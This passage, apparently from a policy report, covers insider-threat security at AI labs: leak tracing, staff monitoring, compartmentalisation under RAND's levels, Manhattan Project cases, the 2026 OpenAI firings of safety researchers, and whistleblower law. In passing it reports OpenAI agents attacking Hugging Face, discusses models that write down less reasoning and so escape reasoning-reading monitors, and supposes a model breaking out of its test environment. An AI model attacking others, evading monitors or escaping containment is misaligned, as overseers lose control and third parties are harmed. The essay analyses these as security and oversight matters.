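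A leaked memo can be traced if each recipient's copy has hidden marks in the file or slightly different wording. Retyping the text removes the hidden marks. Paraphrasing it also removes the differences in wording, whether a reporter describes the memo in his own words or the leaker has a chatbot reword it before sending it. Two recipients who compare their copies will see where the wording differs. Someone who explains an algorithmic insight over lunch leaves no document to trace.

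Differences in fact survive paraphrase better than differences in wording. A lab could date a team meeting to Tuesday in one version of a memo and Wednesday in another. RAND suggests something similar for insights at ISL4, using slightly altered training recipes or settings. The lab must then make sure that none of its staff rely on the altered version, since a wrong setting could ruin an expensive training run. Similarly, a lab that told half its negotiating team that the limit was 30 days and the other half that it was 32 might catch a leaker, but its negotiators would then disagree about what they could sign.

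A marked copy identifies its recipient, who isn't necessarily the leaker. He may have left it on a printer, forwarded it to an assistant or had his account hacked, so investigators need other evidence before they accuse him. They will also waste their time if leadership secretly authorized the disclosure.

Labs have also begun to use AI for this work. OpenAI's security staff reportedly give news articles to a special version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. The tool looks for files or channels that contained the published information and shows who had access to them. The account comes from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The company has also advertised for investigators who would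 combine data from different sources to detect insider threats, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*.

A system that can match meanings as well as words is harder to fool by paraphrase. But a list of people with access is not very informative when it is long, and for Amodei's memo it would have had more than 2,000 names. The method works best on documents that a lab has shown to only a few people, and the lab could interview those people without it.

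### What monitoring does to the staff

The usual objection to monitoring staff is that people who feel watched stop trusting their employer. At ISL4, a security team combines the content of people's messages with records of when they enter buildings, where they travel and whom they meet. Researchers who dislike this can often get a job at another lab, and may take what they know with them. The experts in RAND's study disagreed sharply about whether measures that damage a company's culture were justified.

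Lost trust also harms security. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks in banking and finance. In 31% of the attacks, other people had specific information about the insider's plans or activities, and in 64% of those cases, at least one of these people was a coworker. So a coworker could have warned the company in about one attack in five. People often keep quiet because they are afraid of retaliation or of ruining somebody's career, and they will be more afraid at a company where every report leads to an investigation. They are more likely to speak up if the person they report usually gets some help.

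Some monitoring also protects staff. An access log can quickly clear an innocent suspect, and an employee who is being blackmailed can truthfully say that he would be caught if he complied.

Discrimination by nationality is a more serious problem, because some of the usual warning signs apply to almost any immigrant. Shaw and Sellers list immigration from certain areas, and family visits there, as possible indicators. In discussing Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, they mention that she had spent many summers with her family in Puerto Rico, a US territory. RAND's ISL5 would limit some insights to people cleared by a single country and would generally exclude foreign nationals, who do much of the research at American labs.

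Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees have family in a country whose spies worry the lab, and that three of the five insiders are among them. A lab that watched only this group would be watching 997 innocent people and would miss the other two insiders, even though people in the group are six times as likely as their colleagues to be insiders. US law also generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with some exceptions for national security. A lab can reasonably give extra protection to employees whose relatives a foreign government could threaten, and it can identify them by asking everyone with access to the same secrets about possible coercion, regardless of nationality.

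Monitoring may also discourage staff from raising concerns. Security staff worry about arguments with colleagues and angry messages, and one of the paper's examples is a spy who threatened to sue his supervisor. A safety researcher who keeps objecting to a model's release can look much the same in the data. If he thinks complaining will raise his risk score, he may keep quiet or decide that a reporter is safer to talk to than his boss.

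RAND puts protected reporting at ISL2, a level below behavioural analytics, which seems the right order. The federal rules for contractors also direct staff to government hotlines they can use without fear of reprisal. These hotlines are for security problems on government contracts, so they won't help someone worried that a model is unsafe. A lab could keep safety complaints out of its risk scores. A vengeful employee might then file a complaint as cover, but he would still have to copy the files, which the logs would record.

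## Dividing information into compartments

Monitoring mostly catches insiders after they have started to steal. A lab can also divide up its secrets so that each insider has less to steal. The experts in RAND's study strongly agreed that a lab can't protect its algorithmic insights without doing this.

### What a compartment is

A compartment is a defined body of information with its own list of authorised people and handling rules. A lab might put its methods for cleaning training text in one compartment and the design of its next model in another. An engineer on the first list can't see the model design until someone adds her to the second list, even if she is senior and trusted.

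Classification levels sort information by the damage its disclosure would do. Hundreds of thousands of Americans hold Top Secret clearances, and the government doesn't want all of them to read about every spy satellite, so it also divides its most sensitive intelligence by subject into compartments. To read the material in a compartment, an official needs both the clearance and a place on that compartment's access list. A lab that only labels its files "restricted" and "highly restricted" has levels but no compartments, so if 900 people may read everything marked "highly restricted", one spy among them can take all of it.

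A compartment's rules apply to information in any form, including conversation, whereas ordinary access control only determines who can open a file or log in to a system. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends a strict version of access control, in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. An engineer who needs to get in asks a coworker for time-limited access and gives a business reason. This makes theft harder, but once the engineer has read a file, access control can't stop him from describing it to a friend on another team over lunch, which a compartment's rules forbid.

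Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give two reasons for dividing insights this way. A break-in exposes only part of what the lab knows, and fewer people know everything. They leave the boundaries to each lab but offer examples, such as separating research prototypes from finished products, existing abilities from future plans, or techniques that improve AI in general from techniques specific to dangerous abilities. The last of these could be useful in talks about testing, because officials who want to know whether a model can hack into a power station need to see much more about the techniques specific to dangerous abilities than about the general ones.

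### From good manners to separate buildings

RAND's insight security levels require stricter compartments at each step. ISL1 has none.

| Level | What keeps compartments apart | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Managers' judgment | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal lists, enforced by software | Codewords, a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment, alerts about unusual transfers |
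| ISL4 | Encryption | Separate keys, few or no shared databases, independent attempts to break through each boundary |
| ISL5 | Separate people and buildings | No one works in two top compartments, staff carry data between them by hand, each has its own suppliers |

At ISL2, anyone who wants to share sensitive research widely has to justify it. This rule takes very few resources, but it depends on busy managers remembering to apply it. The report is inconsistent about when a lab needs written lists of who may see what. One summary table includes them at ISL2, while the detailed descriptions introduce them at ISL3.

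At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, and the record of what each codeword means is also secret. The company's login system reads the authorisation list, so removing a name cuts off that person's access to every connected system. Other software looks for people collecting material from several compartments.

But an administrator or a skilled hacker might be able to change those lists. At ISL4, the lab therefore encrypts each compartment's files with separate keys, so someone who steals one compartment's keys can't read another's files. Even a spy planted by a foreign service should get only one area of the lab's research.

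At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, because encryption can't separate two secrets that the same person knows. Moving to another compartment requires a formal review and perhaps a cooling-off period. Their buildings meet the US government's standards for its own compartmented intelligence. The lab doesn't relax these rules even when its systems are down. The paper acknowledges that compartments are particularly hard to maintain in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

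### One fact for Dr. Chen

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a fictional lab whose training team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, who works on a different team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a spy on her team could obtain |
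|---|---|---|
| No precautions | A colleague pastes the recipe into a chat channel with dozens of readers | The recipe |
| ISL1 | She reads it in the training team's files, which any employee can open | The recipe |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who shares a summary | The summary, or more if the leader is careless |
| ISL3 | The compartment's owner approves a summary, which goes through a monitored channel | The summary, with a record of the transfer |
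| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark | The summary, in a copy that investigators can trace |
| ISL5 | Two researchers write it, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it to her building | The summary, but not the names of the people who wrote it |

This spy's employer gains the most from ISL2, which is also the cheapest compartment level. Above ISL2, the spy still gets roughly the same document, and the added protection mainly stops him from getting anything else. At ISL4, a hacker who controls every server in Dr. Chen's compartment still learns nothing more about the recipe. This helps a lot against a foreign intelligence service, but much less against a disgruntled colleague who can't hack.

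The summary is the weak point because the details that help Dr. Chen can also help a rival. If it includes the fact that the recipe works best with a lot of computer code in the data, a spy who reads it learns that the recipe exists and where to start experimenting.

Summaries that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. If the recipe has ten settings, for example, ten summaries that each reveal one setting will reveal the whole recipe. The compartment's owner therefore has to judge each new summary together with all the earlier ones. Software that looks for sudden bursts of requests probably wouldn't detect ten requests spread over a year.

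None of this stops a spy on the training team, who gets the recipe at every level because the job requires it.

### Klaus Fuchs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had a spy like this. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wrote in his memoirs that compartmentalisation was "the very heart of security". Most people on the project were supposed to know only what their jobs required.

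Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he arrived in New York with a British team in December 1943. He worked there on one method of separating the uranium needed for a bomb. After he confessed in 1950, he told a British official that he had grasped the scale of the American programme, and the importance of plutonium, only after he moved to the Los Alamos laboratory in August 1944. If that is true, the compartments had worked fairly well until then, because he could give the Soviets only what he knew about uranium.

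At Los Alamos he worked on the theory of implosion, the method for setting off the plutonium bomb. His job now required him to know much of what Moscow most wanted to learn, and in 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the bomb.

Groves might have blamed this on too little compartmentalisation. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had persuaded him to let scientists discuss their problems with other teams, including at a regular colloquium. Stricter rules would have kept some things from Fuchs, but they could not have hidden his own work from him. They might also have delayed the bomb, which is why Oppenheimer wanted open discussion.

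Like Fuchs, the physicist Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass passed information from Los Alamos to the Soviets, who could compare the accounts. A lab that relies on compartments should expect a determined state to recruit people in more than one of them.

The Americans had also relied on British assurances about Fuchs. A lab relies on similar assurances when it gives a government tester or visiting evaluator access to a compartment because another organisation has vetted them. The lab can limit what that person sees, but it depends on the other organisation having vetted them well.

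### The tanks at Oak Ridge

The same project also shows how compartments can hide a danger. Huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium for the bomb. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, described what happened at Oak Ridge in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*.

According to Feynman, his colleague Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and saw workers moving a tank of uranium solution, who planned to handle more highly enriched uranium the same way. The Army had calculated that the plant would never hold enough uranium for a bomb and concluded there was no danger. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are much better at keeping a chain reaction going, so a reaction can start in a tank of solution with far less uranium than a bomb needs. The reaction wouldn't destroy the town, but its radiation could kill people nearby.

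The people storing the uranium didn't know this, because Army rules barred them from learning the physics of the bomb. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it and told him to say, if the officers objected, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff understood how neutrons behaved. The colonel in charge thought about it for a few minutes and agreed, and the engineers then changed their plans.

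Feynman told this story 30 years later, and he was a gifted storyteller who comes out of it well. Denise Kiernan's history *The Girls of Atomic City* (2013) confirms how little many workers knew, but not how close the plant came to an accident. It describes young women at Oak Ridge who spent the war adjusting dials without knowing that they were separating uranium. The physical danger was real. In June 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation, though wartime secrecy did not cause that accident.

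If Feynman was right, nobody deliberately withheld a safety warning. The Army knew how much uranium the plant would hold, and Los Alamos knew what water does to neutrons. Only somebody who knew both could see the danger. An AI lab could have the same problem if one team changes how a model reasons and another team, which tests the model by reading its written reasoning, doesn't hear about the change.

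### What labs say they do

Public information about labs' compartments comes mostly from the labs themselves or from unnamed employees.

In May 2025 Anthropic put a new security standard, ASL-3, into effect. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, centred on model weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic adds in a longer report on the standard that the company limits how fast data can leave its systems. All of this is self-reported. These measures control access to a file and would do little to stop two researchers from discussing a training method.

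The standard also excluded the most dangerous insiders. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes Anthropic's policy as treating "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" as out of scope. The policy did cover ordinary employees who might try to steal weights, but a lab working only to this standard would not have claimed to be safe from a spy like Klaus Fuchs.

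OpenAI seems to have built compartments in a stricter sense. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company developed projects under a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project could see information about it. During work on o1, an early reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Both accounts relied on unnamed people who had spoken to the Financial Times, one of whom complained, "You either had everything or nothing."

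That complaint describes a compartment without summaries, where Dr. Chen would have received either the whole recipe, which is bad for security, or no answer, which is bad for her work. OpenAI later refined the system. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported that OpenAI described its new security measures as part of a broader investment, not a response to a particular incident. OpenAI's own document on security for partnerships with governments mentions insider threats and "zero-trust architecture", meaning systems that check every request, even those from inside the company's network.

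Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier labs were between levels 2 and 3 of RAND's five levels for protecting model weights, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Thiergart co-leads a task force on protecting AI labs from the most capable states, and she based the estimate on her own dealings with the companies. The estimate is now more than a year old.

By autumn 2026, model designs had become some of the labs' most closely guarded secrets, even from outside safety evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The team has six people, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But Anthropic told its staff not to share certain categories of information with the team, including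 "model architectures", which the company said had a high risk of leaking, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The company also restricts what evaluators can pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could say which of its findings depended on redacted evidence, but its readers, like Dr. Chen, have a summary that they can't check against the original.

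OpenAI had a similar internal argument during the inquiry into its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, The Wall Street Journal reported. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, worried that METR would get too little access.

Labs have a good reason to keep model designs from evaluators, since one careless conversation could give a design to a rival. But some safety questions depend on the design. In 2026, AI researchers were discussing new models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. An evaluator who reads the written reasoning to catch bad behaviour needs to know how much is missing. Without that information, the evaluator is in much the same position as the workers with the tanks at Oak Ridge. The lab could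 tell evaluators how much less the model writes down without explaining how the design works, but it would first have to realise that they need to know.

### Speed, morale and missed hazards

Thiergart says that the extreme compartmentalisation of many secret US government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI labs, even though her task force wants American labs to be able to reach the highest level of security. RAND's experts largely agreed that the strictest measures are expensive, including those who thought them necessary.

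No one seems to have a good measure of how much compartments slow a lab's work, but it depends heavily on how the lab draws the boundaries. With five compartments, there are ten pairs that may need to exchange summaries, and with ten compartments there are 45. Suppose a researcher needs one fact a week from another compartment, and each summary takes two days to arrive. She loses little time if she can do something else while she waits, but two of every five working days if her experiment can't continue without it.

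People also work less well when they don't know what their work is for. In the same 1975 talk, Feynman described a group of young soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing why. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb. By Feynman's count, the group had solved three problems in nine months before this, and it solved nine in three months afterwards. He credited much of the improvement to the soldiers' new enthusiasm, saying they began to invent better methods and work at night. But Feynman had also become the group's boss by then, so he was not a neutral judge of the reasons.

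Compartments can also make staff unsure whom they may talk to. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers in autumn 2026 over their handling of sensitive information. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account, and the company says it did not punish them for raising safety concerns. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside parties or to raise such concerns. Korbak is a party to the dispute, but if his description is accurate, knowledge of some hazards will stay inside a compartment even when the rules allow staff to report them.

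A lab can reduce this risk by giving a safety officer access to every compartment. The officer could then put together facts that nobody else sees together, as Segrè did at Oak Ridge. But that access would make the job attractive to a spy. A reasonable compromise would be to have three safety officers, each without access to a different third of the compartments. Every pair of compartments would then have at least one officer who knew both, and nobody would know everything.

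### A negotiating team in three compartments

The same method can protect a lab's position in talks with a government. The design below is based on RAND's measures and the cases in this section, and it doesn't describe any lab's actual practice.

In the earlier example, a lab would accept at most 30 days of government testing. If 20 of its people work on the talks and all of them can open one shared folder, the lab could divide the folder into three compartments. Each would have one owner, who is responsible for its access list and approves everything that leaves it.

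| Compartment | Contents | People on the list | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation point | The 30-day limit, what the lab would do if talks failed, possible trades | 5 | Lead negotiator |
| Technical annexes | Details of the unreleased model, test results, draft definitions | 12 | A senior safety researcher |
| Legal strategy | Plans for a court case, weak points in the lab's arguments | 6 | General counsel |

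The lists add up to 23 because the lead negotiator is on all three and the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, is on two. The number of people who know the reservation point has fallen from 20 to five, and the number who know everything has fallen to one. If each person who knew the reservation point had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak would fall from about 2% to 0.5%.

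Even when a lab divides information into compartments, its lead negotiator can do enormous damage because, like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, they need the secrets to do the job. The lab has to rely on careful selection, fair treatment and the other controls for insiders.

The three groups work from sanitised summaries. The engineers might tell the negotiator that testers usually find most serious faults in the first two weeks, without describing the faults or the training methods. The lawyers might say that a clause would weaken the company in court, without explaining the planned argument.

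A negotiator's requests to staff can reveal as much as answers to their questions. If the negotiator asks engineers to draft annexes for tests of 14, 21 and 30 days, the engineers will easily guess that 30 days is the longest test the lab would accept. The negotiator should also ask for a 40-day draft that the lab has no intention of signing. File and folder names need the same care, because a thief would look first in a file called "Walk-away terms".

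The compartments also need protection for different lengths of time. Once the parties sign, the owner of the reservation point can delete most copies and keep one for the renewal. The lab should keep protecting the technical explanations long after the talks end, including the copies its outside lawyers hold.

An AI assistant that can search every document could undermine these compartments. If an engineer asks it how long a test the lab could accept, it may answer from the negotiator's private memo. Each compartment should have its own assistant, with no access to the others' files or chat histories. The lab should also avoid training a widely used model on these documents, since the model might later reproduce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend the same restriction for sensitive insights. The tool that OpenAI reportedly uses to find leakers would need special treatment because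 it can read internal documents and messages, which effectively places it in every compartment.

Officials need similar rules. A government team that drafts its strategy with a commercial AI model should also check which company runs the model and who can read the logs. Otherwise, the team might type the government's reservation point into a system run by the lab it is negotiating with.

The three owners also need a rule for sharing information about dangers. Suppose the model breaks out of its test environment, and the lawyers put the incident in their compartment because it might be evidence in court. The engineers writing the testing annex might never hear about it. A written rule could require any owner who learns of a serious hazard to tell a named safety officer within a day. The lawyers can report what happened without disclosing their legal advice. Staff would also need a way to reach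 the safety officer directly, in case an owner causes a hazard or fails to report one.

Access lists go out of date unless someone maintains them. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, told The Wall Street Journal that the company said it fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier and had opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. An owner who checked the list after every round of talks would have found access like this within weeks.

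The design is hardest to follow under a deadline. On the morning of 4 March 2026, the Pentagon's Emil Michael asked Anthropic to change a single phrase in their draft agreement. To answer such a request, a company has to know what the phrase would allow the model to do, how a court would read it and whether the company would rather walk away. Preparing three written summaries could take days, so the lead negotiator should be able to meet the other two owners in person immediately, get their answers and reply the same afternoon.

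## Leaking, whistleblowing and safety researchers' outside contacts

Besides need-to-know rules on what they may learn, staff need to know whom they may tell. A lab's managers may call any unauthorised disclosure a leak, whether an employee showed a memo to a reporter or asked a friend at a nonprofit for advice. The word can cover at least four different acts, and a rule that suits one can do a lot of harm when a lab applies it to another.

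### Four acts

| Act | Recipient | Typical content | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking to the press | A reporter, and then everyone | Memos, plans, internal disputes | Conscience, anger or office politics |
| Reporting to an authority | A regulator, prosecutor or legislator | Evidence of a danger or a broken rule | To make somebody act |
| Consulting an outside expert | A researcher at another organisation | A technical problem, with or without its details | To get advice or agreement |
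| Selling secrets | A rival or a foreign state | Weights, code, insights | Money, a job or loyalty to the buyer |

The damage from a disclosure depends mostly on who receives it. A newspaper story reaches attackers and rivals at the same time as the public. A regulator can keep the information confidential and may be able to order the lab to fix the problem. An outside expert can't order a fix, but might tell a worried researcher that she has misread her results before she alarms anyone else.

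These acts can be hard to tell apart because recipients pass information on. Anthropic gave its draft bill to a few congressional offices, and it ended up in Politico. Payment doesn't reliably distinguish them either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, so a person can lawfully make money by reporting to an authority. An engineer who joins a rival at twice the salary and tells his new colleagues which experiments failed has arguably sold secrets, even though nobody paid him for any particular one.

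One outsider can also have several roles at once. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. He publicly urged an investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July. METR, the evaluator that OpenAI let in to investigate, then hired him to help read the logs. An OpenAI employee who messaged Greenblatt might have been doing assigned work or breaking the rules, depending on the subject and perhaps on the app used to send the message.

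### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 September 2026 the news site The Information published an article about Astra, OpenAI's newest model. According to The Wall Street Journal, the article claimed that a new technique made Astra more powerful but left less of the written reasoning that safety researchers check for bad behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

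Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. Its security staff called in several employees, including the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. (California generally bars employers from asking for staff's personal messages, except those they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation.) About a week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal.

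OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" in a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. On 9 October its research leaders published a longer statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduced. They wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

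In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they were not The Information's source and did not know who was. They said the article had hurt their efforts to get rival labs to agree on limits to models with hidden reasoning. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared memo for the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to The Information.

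They describe three different reasons for their dismissals:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He says he heard, orally and never in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported. He had used both OpenAI's own Slack and Signal to talk to Greenblatt.
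- Balesni says he lost his job for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal on hidden reasoning, and says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he had removed the company's secrets first.
- Wang says OpenAI cited the executive's email that she opened. In her account, her phone mixed his inbox with hers, and she told him about the mistake within minutes.

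OpenAI told Forlini that it had found clear violations of its information policies, but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face inquiry. This is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard, though parts of both accounts could be true. An employee can break a rule without giving away a secret by discussing a permitted subject with a permitted person over a forbidden app. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because they delete the evidence that could have cleared Korbak. He calls them a basic security practice, and they do protect a conversation if somebody steals the phone.

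OpenAI may have good reasons not to explain the firings, such as the researchers' privacy or the secrecy of the information, but without an explanation nobody outside the company can tell whether the three researchers did something serious. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. The representatives wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

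The members of Congress called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but no public account describes them reporting anything to an authority. The three say they consulted outside experts with the company's knowledge, while OpenAI at first suspected a leak. The law treats whistleblowing, leaking and authorized consultation very differently.

Balesni has since said part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

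### Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024

OpenAI had fired safety researchers over alleged leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov after an internal investigation, and at first nobody outside the company knew what they had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people.

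Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Aschenbrenner. He says that after a major security incident he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's protection against the theft of its algorithmic secrets "egregiously insufficient", and shared it with some board members. According to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, the company then warned him that his worries about Chinese espionage were racist and unconstructive. Later it searched his work files and fired him over a brainstorming document on safety and security he had given three outside researchers for feedback. Aschenbrenner says he had checked the document for sensitive information and that sharing such documents was normal at the company. OpenAI apparently objected to a planning date in the document, which he thought harmless because the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said similar things in public.

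OpenAI said it disagreed with many of Aschenbrenner's claims about its work, but didn't publish its own account of his dismissal. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi noted that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and warned readers that they had only one side of the story.

If his account is right, he reported a security concern to the board in a memo, which a lab that fears theft ought to welcome, and separately sent a document to outsiders to consult them. OpenAI gave the document as its reason for firing him, but he believes the real reason was the memo. Nobody can rule that out from the public record, but a company could also sincerely fire someone for a breach and be glad to see him go.

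The two cases differ in how much OpenAI told the people it fired. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which document he should not have shared, so he could argue in public that it was trivial. The three researchers fired in 2026 say they never received a written explanation. The same blogger, thezvi, suggested in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the earlier case might have influenced the later one, since being specific had made OpenAI look worse. If so, the company has learned to disclose less, which makes it harder for its remaining staff to work out what is allowed.

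### What the law protects

An American federal law of 2016, 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b), gives the widest protection against trade-secret claims. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employees may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity doesn't stop an employer from firing them, and it doesn't excuse breaking into a computer to get the evidence. During a lab's negotiations with a government, an employee who also wants to strengthen the officials' bargaining position could lose the immunity, because reporting would not be their only purpose.

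California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the problem. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as Anthropic's draft bill, applied to a single incident. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so a contractor, or an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger, must rely on other protections.

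The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close some of these gaps across the United States. It would protect employees, former staff and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their superiors about violations of federal law, failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, or security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI. The last category would probably have covered Aschenbrenner's memo. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, and unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

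In the European Union, the AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive to anyone who reports an infringement of the Act, with full effect since August 2026. The directive protects workers, former workers and contractors, and if someone is dismissed after reporting, the employer must prove that the dismissal had other grounds. It also goes further than the American laws in protecting disclosures to the press. Someone may go public if the authorities have not acted within a set time, usually three months, or if the public is in imminent danger.

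| Law | Reporting to an authority | Leaking to the press | Consulting an outside expert | Lawful but dangerous practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | Yes, to US officials, but only against trade-secret claims | No | Only a lawyer | No |
| SB 53 | Yes, for safety staff | No | No | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the company fails to respond to a serious danger |
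| EU directive | Yes | In limited circumstances | No | Mostly no, unless it defeats the purpose of a rule |

None of these laws protects selling secrets, and none clearly protects consulting another AI researcher. Most of what the three OpenAI researchers say they did would therefore be unprotected, although SB 53 might apply if one of them could show that warning a superior about a catastrophic risk had contributed to the dismissal.

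The American immunity covers disclosures to American officials but not foreign ones, so a researcher in San Francisco who sends a trade secret to officials in Brussels can't rely on it. It is also unclear whether a European court could get her job back if she were fired.

Staff also have to know their rights, and their contracts may lead them to think they have none. Senators questioned OpenAI in 2024 about its nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements. A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the senators' requests would not be enough to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

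California's protection could shrink too. If a federal law like Anthropic's draft bill overrode the state's rules on incident reports and risk disclosure, employees would have fewer violations to report, even if the ban on retaliation survived.

### Should labs punish all unauthorised sharing?

A lab's security chief could argue for it like this:

1. Some of a lab's secrets would do serious harm in the hands of a rival or a hostile state, and many are short enough to give away in a conversation.
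2. An employee who shares one can't control where it goes next, and often can't tell which details matter.
3. A well-meant disclosure can look just like a sale, and a spy who gets caught will claim good intentions.
4. Other teams will show their work to safety staff only if they trust them to keep quiet.
5. If the lab excuses some unauthorised sharing, more people will share, trust will fall, and spies will have a better excuse.
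6. So the lab must punish all of it.

The first two premises are strong. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' work on insights supports the first, and the second follows because harmless summaries can together reveal a secret. OpenAI itself made the fourth when it told CBS News that its safety teams see internal insights that require deep trust. The fourth premise deserves more attention than it gets, because if model designers stop talking to safety researchers, the lab becomes less safe even if the researchers were right to speak out.

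The third premise is weaker, because investigators can look at what someone shared and whether anyone paid him. The fifth depends on whom the threat of punishment deters. As an invented example, suppose that each year 97 safety staff want to ask an outsider about something confidential, and three other employees want to sell secrets. A rule of instant dismissal might deter 60 of the 97 but none of the sellers, who already risk prison. If one in 20 of those 60 conversations would have carelessly given away something important, the rule prevents three careless disclosures and 57 harmless conversations, some of which might have exposed a real hazard. The case for severe punishment therefore rests much more on preventing carelessness by well-meaning staff than on deterring spies.

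The conclusion also assumes that staff know what is unauthorised. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked on the Hugging Face inquiry. Punishing someone for breaking a rule that did not yet exist mostly teaches colleagues to avoid the whole subject. The word "all" is also too strong, since SB 53 forbids punishing staff for some reports to officials.

### Do safety staff need outside contacts?

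The opposite argument has its own premises:

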